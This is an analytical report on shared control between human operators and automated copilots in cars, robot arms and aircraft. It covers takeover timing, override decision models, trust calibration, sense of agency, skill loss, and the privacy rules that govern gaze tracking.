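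Where drivers look in those first seconds may explain part of the delay. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) put 34 people in a real Peugeot 308 surrounded by a projected road. The car drove itself for parts of the route, and a dashboard tablet, lights and sounds signalled when to take over, which drivers did by steering or pressing a pedal. Nobody had another task, so they should have found it easier to return to driving than people using a phone would.

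Cai and colleagues estimate that the share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet during takeovers was roughly five times as high as during automated driving and nine times as high as during manual driving. (This contradicts the paper's text, which states that the tablet drew more attention during automation than during handovers.) The share spent looking outside was about a third lower during takeovers than during automated driving. They also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others in which looks at the instruments rose to 40% after a takeover request, then fell below 30% once drivers had control.

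Drivers understandably look at the device giving the instructions, but this takes their eyes off the road just when they need to see it. Cai and colleagues don't report takeover times, so their results don't show whether looking at the tablet slowed anyone down. If it does slow drivers, a spoken request or a message projected near the road ahead would be better than one on a dashboard screen.

### When taking over is worth the cost

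Taking over has a price, in effort and in the risk of the transition itself. The Flip-Team model, which Banik and Hovakimyan published in August 2026, treats the decision as a calculation. Let D be the advantage of human control, meaning the future cost that the team avoids if the human takes over now. Let H be the human's cost of switching, and p the probability that her attempt to override actually transfers control. They call p the override propensity. She pays H either way but gains D only with probability p, so trying is worthwhile when

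D > H / p

With a switching cost of 1, the operator's advantage over the copilot has to exceed 5 if p, the probability that she follows through, is 0.2, but only 1.1 if p is 0.9. An operator who is unlikely to follow through should therefore leave the copilot in charge unless it is doing much worse than she would.

The copilot can also agree to hand over control, which makes the transfer certain but adds the copilot's own switching cost, A. Compared with an override, agreement increases the expected gain by (1 − p) × D, so it is better when D exceeds A / (1 − p). If both switching costs are 1 and p is 0.9, the human should act alone when D is between 1.1 and 10, and the two should agree on a handover when D is above 10.

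The rule printed in the paper gives the wrong answer for a reluctant operator. With p at 0.2 and both costs at 1, it calls for an agreed handover once D exceeds 1.25. But an agreed handover costs 2 in total, so it is a net loss until D exceeds 2. Above 2, an agreed handover is always the best choice, and the threshold of 5 matters only if the copilot does not agree to hand over. This is a practical argument for copilots that offer to hand over, since the offer helps most with the operators who are least likely to override.

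Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor descending to a set altitude. The "human" was a second program that corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost with Flip-Team was 40.5, which is 6% lower than with the simulated human always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the autopilot always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match its table. A simpler rule that gave control to the human whenever the error was large had the highest average cost, 55.3, partly because it ignored the cost of switching.

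Each run lasted three seconds and included 1.8 changes of control on average. Real drivers need about three seconds for a single takeover, so the simulation left out the most important delay. Banik and Hovakimyan also chose the values of p by hand and say these values still need to be calibrated on people.

That calibration may be harder than it looks, because p in the equations is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, but the proposed way to measure it is to count how often the operator chooses to override. An operator with an excellent copilot will rarely override it, however alert she is. Her measured p would be low, and the model would treat her as unreliable at taking over. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting such an operator, but here the alarms would be unnecessary.

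### Telling an override from an error

The model assumes the copilot can recognise an override. Many copilots are designed to correct bad commands, and they treat the operator's input as a noisy estimate of what she wants. When she deliberately steers against such a copilot, it may classify her command as noise and correct it. For example, IDA replaces any command that is worse than its own for every listed goal, so it could keep replacing an operator's commands indefinitely if her goal isn't on the list.

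Suppose an operator with a tremor steers against the copilot 10 times on purpose and 50 times by accident. Only about 17% of these contrary commands are deliberate. A copilot that corrected all 60 would be right 50 times, but it would also block all 10 deliberate overrides.

Better evidence can separate the two. Suppose that 90% of the deliberate commands last longer than half a second, but only 10% of the accidental ones do. Among those that last, 9 are deliberate and 5 accidental, so the probability rises to 64%. If she also looks in the direction she is steering in 80% of the deliberate cases and 40% of the accidental ones, it rises to 78%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the two clues are independent once her intention is fixed.)

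| Remedy | Why it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Effort threshold | People tend to push harder when they mean it | A weak operator may not reach it, and a panicking one will |
| Persistence | Slips are usually brief | Half a second's wait is 17 metres at 120 km/h |
| Separate channel, such as a button or spoken word | People seldom use it by accident | The operator has to remember it and find it under stress |
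| Gaze as a second signal | People usually look where they mean to steer | The tracker can fail, and in an emergency people may look at the hazard instead |

An effort threshold, which gives the operator control when she pushes hard enough, suits a car better than an assistive robot arm, whose operator may need help because she can't push hard or steadily. A separate control, such as a switch, gives the clearest evidence that the operator wants to override, but she has to know to use it. The 737 MAX's cutout switches had one meaning and worked immediately for the crew that used them, but that crew took nearly four minutes to realize they should.

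UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires a turn of the wheel to pass a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the car. The threshold must take account of whether the driver is attentive, which the car can judge from her gaze or head movements. This makes a driver who knocks the wheel while reaching for her phone less likely to take control by accident. The car may also weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision.

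Using gaze to accept an override sooner is safer than using it to reject one. A driver who swerves away from a child may keep her eyes on the child, so her gaze and her steering point in different directions. A copilot that took the mismatch for a slip would resist her as she tried to avoid the child. A firm, sustained push should still be enough to override the copilot, wherever the operator is looking.

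By the cost rule for interventions, if resisting a deliberate override is ten times as bad as letting a slip through, the copilot should yield whenever the probability that the operator means a contrary command exceeds 9%. In the example, it should yield to every contrary command, even without further evidence. This would also suspend its help during 50 slips, which may be more than an operator with a tremor can tolerate. One compromise is to suspend help only briefly after each contrary command and give the operator a button that keeps the copilot off until she ends the override.

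## Trust, the sense of control and skill

An override protects the operator only if she uses it when the copilot is wrong and leaves it alone when the copilot is right. Whether she does depends partly on how much she trusts the copilot. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. The operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the copilot can do. It is called overtrust when it exceeds the copilot's ability and distrust when it falls short.

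### Calibrated trust

Trust is easy to confuse with three other things that researchers measure in the same experiments.

| | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Expecting the copilot to help | Questionnaires |
| Reliance | Letting the copilot act | Records of how much help people accept and when they take over |
| Liking | Preferring one system to another | Choices and rankings |
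| Sense of control | Feeling that one is causing the machine's movements | Questionnaires, or people's estimates of the delay between an action and its effect |

An operator can trust a copilot without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of someone who has no time to switch the automation on, or who finds that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also don't always prefer the system that performs best. In the hindsight-optimization trial, they tended to prefer blending although they knew it was slower. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, say calibrated trust is reflected in the absence of both misuse (relying on automation where it fails) and disuse (rejecting it where it works). That absence is an imperfect sign of calibrated trust, since an operator who is too busy to intervene may rely on a good copilot that she doesn't trust.

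Trust can also be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a copilot saves 9 seconds when it reaches for the right object and adds 48 when it reaches for the wrong one, roughly the figures for aggressive help in Dragan and Srinivasa's study. It is wrong 5% of the time at a tidy table and 25% of the time at a cluttered one, and the operator works equally often at both. She believes it is wrong 15% of the time at either table, which is the correct average. Help saves time overall if the error rate is below about 16%, so she accepts it at both tables. She saves about 6 seconds per grasp at the tidy table and loses about 5 at the cluttered one, an average saving of about half a second. If she accepted help only at the tidy table, she would save an average of about 3 seconds per grasp across both tables.

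Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that trust changes little while the automation's ability changes a lot. They also want trust to be specific to each function. A driver may be right to trust her car to stay in its lane but wrong to trust it to notice a stationary lorry.

Raising trust is therefore a different aim from calibrating it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) describes a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. Its planner balances the car's influence over that driver against the driver's trust. People trusted this planner more than earlier ones, which kept their influence by being unpredictable, and it merged about as well. But a planner whose objective rewards trust could also gain trust it doesn't deserve.

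### Over-reliance and under-use

Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. Over-reliance also appeared in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, where 28% of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. The experiment did not measure trust directly, but almost all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They may have exaggerated this expectation, since drivers who have just crashed have a motive to blame the car, but their failure to steer is harder to dispute.

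Under-use is harder to demonstrate. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how much help people choose. They gave 24 people a joystick to steer a robot arm and a dial to set the assistance level, γ, from 0 to 1. The copilot had the object's position from the start and always steered straight toward it, so more help generally meant a shorter path.

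People mostly used less help than was available. The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, near 1 in only about 20%, and at 0 in about 5%. However, the dial started at 0.5 and the researchers had told participants that speed didn't matter, so many people may simply have left it alone. In two-thirds of the trials, nobody moved it once the arm was under way.

Collier and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall that is less open to this objection. Participants adjusted the rule for sharing control themselves, and they chose rules that performed worse than the best one, even after trying the best one. Neither result shows distrust, because someone may trust a copilot completely and still want to steer. That choice counts as under-use only if the person wants the shortest path.

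### When help makes people feel less in charge

In another part of the same experiment, Collier and colleagues set γ themselves and hid it from the participants. People grasped an object twice in each round, then rated four statements about the second grasp, such as whether the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the ratings fell and the paths became shorter. Across the rated grasps, sense of control and path length had a positive correlation of 0.52. Much of this could be because γ affects both, so it doesn't show that feeling in control makes people less efficient. Some people took nearly the shortest path and still rated their control above neutral.

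People could usually tell two levels of help apart when they differed by 0.2 or more, but most judged levels 0.1 apart to be equal. Operators might therefore not notice when a copilot changes its share of the steering in small steps. The help would feel smoother, but operators would find it harder to know how much of the steering was their own.

Automation can strengthen a person's sense of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Participants' sense of control increased with the level of automation and began to decline only above 90%.

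One explanation is that people compare what they expected with what happened. In the tracking task, the software helped the participant keep the cursor on a visible target, so it mostly produced the movement the participant wanted. In the grasping task, the arm could visibly depart from the direction the person was pushing. Collier and colleagues propose measuring that departure as the angle between the operator's command and the machine's actual movement.

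In the cup scene from the start of this report, the operator pushes straight ahead while the copilot also steers left towards the cup. The angle is 6 degrees at γ = 0.25 and 27 degrees at γ = 1. If she pushes in the copilot's direction, the angle is zero at every γ. On this account, a copilot could help a lot without making her feel overruled, as long as it helps in the direction she has chosen. The experiment can't confirm this, because the angle tended to grow with γ. A better test would hold γ constant and vary only how much the two commands differ.

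Liang and colleagues also found that people who had help rated their sense of control higher. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 6.07 for people who steered both arms by hand, 6.70 for those whose help depended on the geometry of the task, and 7.47 for those whose help depended on their estimated emotional state. Each group had only ten people, and the researchers report no significance test for these ratings. It is also doubtful that responding to emotion explains the highest average, since the software identified the operator's state correctly only 26% of the time. Always guessing "focused" would probably have done better, because operators spent most of their time in that state. Some people with geometry-based help overlooked the on-screen notices that help was starting, which led to minor conflicts over the controls.

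All of these ratings depend on people judging their own experience. People also tend to underestimate the delay between an action and its result when they caused the result, so their estimates of the delay can serve as a less direct measure of their sense of control. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator study in which people changed an aircraft's heading to avoid a conflict, with four levels of automation. The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed, which suggests that people felt less like the cause.

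People can also feel in control when they are not. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key. In 86% of the trials, the circle stopped by itself whatever they did, and the researchers had told them that such trials existed. People still felt more in control when the circle flashed as they pressed the key. A designer could therefore improve a copilot's ratings with a well-timed click or light that gives the operator no influence. Questionnaires about control need to be accompanied by a test of actual control, such as whether the operator can make the machine do something the copilot would not.

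Actual control includes choosing the goal. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, one person called full autonomy the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full autonomy, even though autonomy took much less effort. Letting people take over when they want may be enough to avoid this dissatisfaction. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared continuous shared control of a telepresence robot with letting users press a button to take over from the self-driving robot, and reported similar outcomes.

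Other people's involvement may also affect the sense of control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Involving a third party, such as a remote operator or an outside programmer, reduced their sense of control more than the robot's autonomy did. They also cared more about keeping control when a task seemed riskier. The sample was small and mostly young women, and survey answers may not match how people feel with a real robot. But the finding about third parties is relevant to copilots that call a remote human for help.

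### Showing the operator what the copilot infers

An operator who can see which object the copilot is heading for can correct a wrong guess before the arm has moved far. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested how much to show the operator. Their copilot inferred the goal from the joystick and camera images and blended its command with the operator's. The researchers varied only the feedback.

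Twenty-five people used a robot arm for two tasks. In the shelving task, they put drinks and mustard bottles on separate shelves. In the sorting task, they picked three items for recycling from a cluttered table. Each person tried all six conditions in both tasks, then chose a favourite condition for each task.

| Condition | What the operator saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
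|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing, and no help | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | A box, name and confidence score for every candidate | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse auditory | The name of the likeliest object whenever it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich auditory | The names and confidence scores of the leading candidates | 0% | 8% |

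All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time during which the copilot had the right goal, and none was significantly better than another. The software was identical, so the improvement must have come from the operators, who could see or hear a mistake and steer differently. The copilot also changed goals less often with feedback. Belsare and colleagues count these changes as corrections by the operator, but changes would also be rare if the copilot stayed on the wrong object because nobody corrected it. The drop is encouraging only because the copilot was also right more often.

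Showing the full belief was not consistently better than naming the most likely object. Trust rose significantly only with the sparse visual display in the sorting task, from 4.56 without feedback to 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores while shelving but never looked at them while sorting. Another found the rich spoken feedback too distracting.

Another drawback of the rich spoken feedback was that the robot mentioned only objects with a confidence above 40%. If the scores add up to 100%, three equally likely objects would each get about 33%, and the robot would say nothing just when the operator most needed to make her intention clear. A short spoken "not sure" might be more useful than a list of percentages.

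The trust ratings also don't test calibration. A higher average could mean that people understood the copilot better, or that a confident-looking box impressed them. To tell which, researchers would have to compare people's trust when the copilot was right with their trust when it was wrong. Good feedback should make the difference larger, even if average trust falls.

### Learning with a copilot

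A copilot's help can hide the operator's mistakes from her. If she steers 10 degrees too far and a perfect copilot has 80% of the command, the machine turns only 2 degrees too far, and she may conclude that she steers well. Help that leaves her sense of control intact could make this worse, since she would take credit for the copilot's corrections.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed a copilot that tries to teach as well as help. It steers learners towards situations that should improve their skill, such as entering a bend slightly off the ideal line. To find those situations, the software estimates how learnable each state s is:

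φ(s) = expected score from s with help − expected score from s without help

The idea is that a learner gains little where she already does well alone or does badly even with help. The software rescales φ to between 0 and 1, plans a few steps ahead, and picks a path with a good combination of learnability and expected performance. It also sets its share of the command to γ × (1 − φ), which is smaller where φ is high. With γ at 0.8 and φ at 0.75, the copilot's share is 0.2, so the learner feels most of the effect of her actions.

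This formula measures how much the copilot's help improves the score, which is not quite the same as how much someone can learn. A strong copilot can get a complete beginner through a bend that is far too hard for her. The difference between her scores with and without help would then be large, so the software would send her to that bend and withdraw its help.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator, with 30 people racing and 30 parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with ordinary blended help at γ = 0.8, ten with the new method and ten without help. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practising, so the researchers could measure what each person had learned.

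In racing, the new method improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as blended help did. Practising without help improved them even more, but those drivers had more than twice as many collisions during practice. The new method did better than unassisted practice on smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving. In parking, its clearest advantage was at a starting angle that people had not practised, where the gain was more than seven times that from blended help. Blended help was the safest way to practise parking.

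The ratios are less impressive than they sound because they divide by the gain from blended help, which was very small. The comparison with unassisted practice matters more, and it shows a trade-off between fewer collisions and slower progress. A learner in a simulator can crash without getting hurt, so she may do best without help if she only wants a fast lap. In a real car, halving the collisions could easily justify slower progress.

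The experiment also measured how beginners learn within about an hour. The paper's title refers to reducing skill loss, which affects people who already have a skill and stop practising it. Testing for that reduction would take experienced operators and months of use.

### Manual flying

Aviation has better evidence about skill loss, although it comes from autopilots, which take over completely, rather than copilots that share the controls. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation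 was flying did worse on these tasks.

Pilots' handling of the controls can deteriorate too. In 2010, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that how airline pilots moved the controls was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently. Both studies compare pilots at one point in time, so neither proves that automation caused the differences. In 2013, the FAA nevertheless advised airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually.

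Shared control might preserve more handling skill, because the operator keeps moving the controls. But if the copilot plans the route and corrects her errors, she could lose the judgement that Casner and colleagues found most vulnerable. Regular periods without help would let her practise and show how well she steers alone. Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* reports that a speaker at an October 2026 safety meeting told pilots they must know when automation stops helping. Pilots who never fly without it will find that hard to judge.

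### Being watched

A copilot that tracks gaze may change the behaviour it measures. In a 2011 experiment, Evan Risko and Alan Kingstone left people in a room with a swimsuit calendar on the wall. Those wearing an eye tracker avoided looking at the calendar. A later study by Eleni Nasiopoulos and colleagues found that the effect disappeared within ten minutes but returned when something drew people's attention back to the tracker.

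This suggests that a silent tracker affects gaze only briefly, which fits with several of Aronson and Admoni's participants forgetting about their trackers. But a car that keeps warning the driver about her eyes reminds her of the camera each time. She may then look at the road more, as intended, or learn to face forward while thinking about something else. Neither experiment involved driving, so how often this happens is unknown.

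Gaze data can also reveal information unrelated to steering. In a 2020 review, Jacob Kröger and colleagues listed studies that had used eye movements to infer people's identity, age, personality, drug use, sexual interests and physical or mental illness. Many of these inferences depend on accurate trackers and carefully chosen pictures, so a dashboard camera would support fewer of them. But a camera that detects drowsiness already collects information about fatigue, and months of recordings could show which shops and advertisements a driver looks at.

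Wrong inferences can also do harm. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that used readers' gaze to infer which parts of a text they had found difficult. The 36 participants wore camera glasses while reading, then discussed the text with the assistant. They answered 96% of factual questions correctly, compared with 89% after using a version without gaze, but did not do significantly better on questions that tested deeper understanding.

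Five participants reported that the assistant had mistaken rereading or skimming for difficulty. One said the parts they reread were "the parts I understood the best". A reader can correct such a mistake in conversation, but a driver may never get the chance to correct a report of "confusion" or "inattention" sent to an employer.

### Privacy rules and safeguards

EU Regulation 2019/2144, which made distraction warnings compulsory in new cars, requires the warning system to work as a closed loop. The system may not keep more data than it needs, must delete the data immediately after processing and may never make it available to third parties. These rules would make it difficult for the system to learn a driver's gaze habits over months, although such learning could make its inferences more accurate.

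Other gaze-tracking copilots come under general law. The EU's data-protection regulation covers gaze records that relate to an identifiable person and gives extra protection to health information. The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble does not count fatigue as an emotion and gives pilots and drivers as examples. An employer may therefore monitor a lorry driver for drowsiness, but would need the safety exception to use a system designed to detect frustration, such as that of Liang and colleagues.

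The United States has no general federal privacy law. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of a person's iris or face geometry, and lorry drivers have sued makers of in-cab cameras under that law. The law does not mention gaze direction, so a system that records only where someone looks might fall outside it.

Danry and colleagues recommend telling people what a system senses and infers, keeping as little raw data as possible, and letting people control when sensing is active and how others use the data. They also recommend protecting bystanders, whom an outward-facing camera may record. Their assistant treats each inference as a guess and prompts the reader to confirm it before explaining anything.

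Their prototype shows how demanding these recommendations are. It sent a picture of whatever the reader was facing to a remote language model every half second, a rate of 7,200 an hour. A copilot for a car or robot arm could avoid much of this by processing the images on board and keeping only the current estimate of where the operator is looking. Asking for confirmation suits a robot arm reaching for a cup better than a car about to brake. An off switch is also harder to provide when gaze is a safety check, but the operator could still have a choice if turning the camera off disables hands-free steering and lets her drive the car herself.
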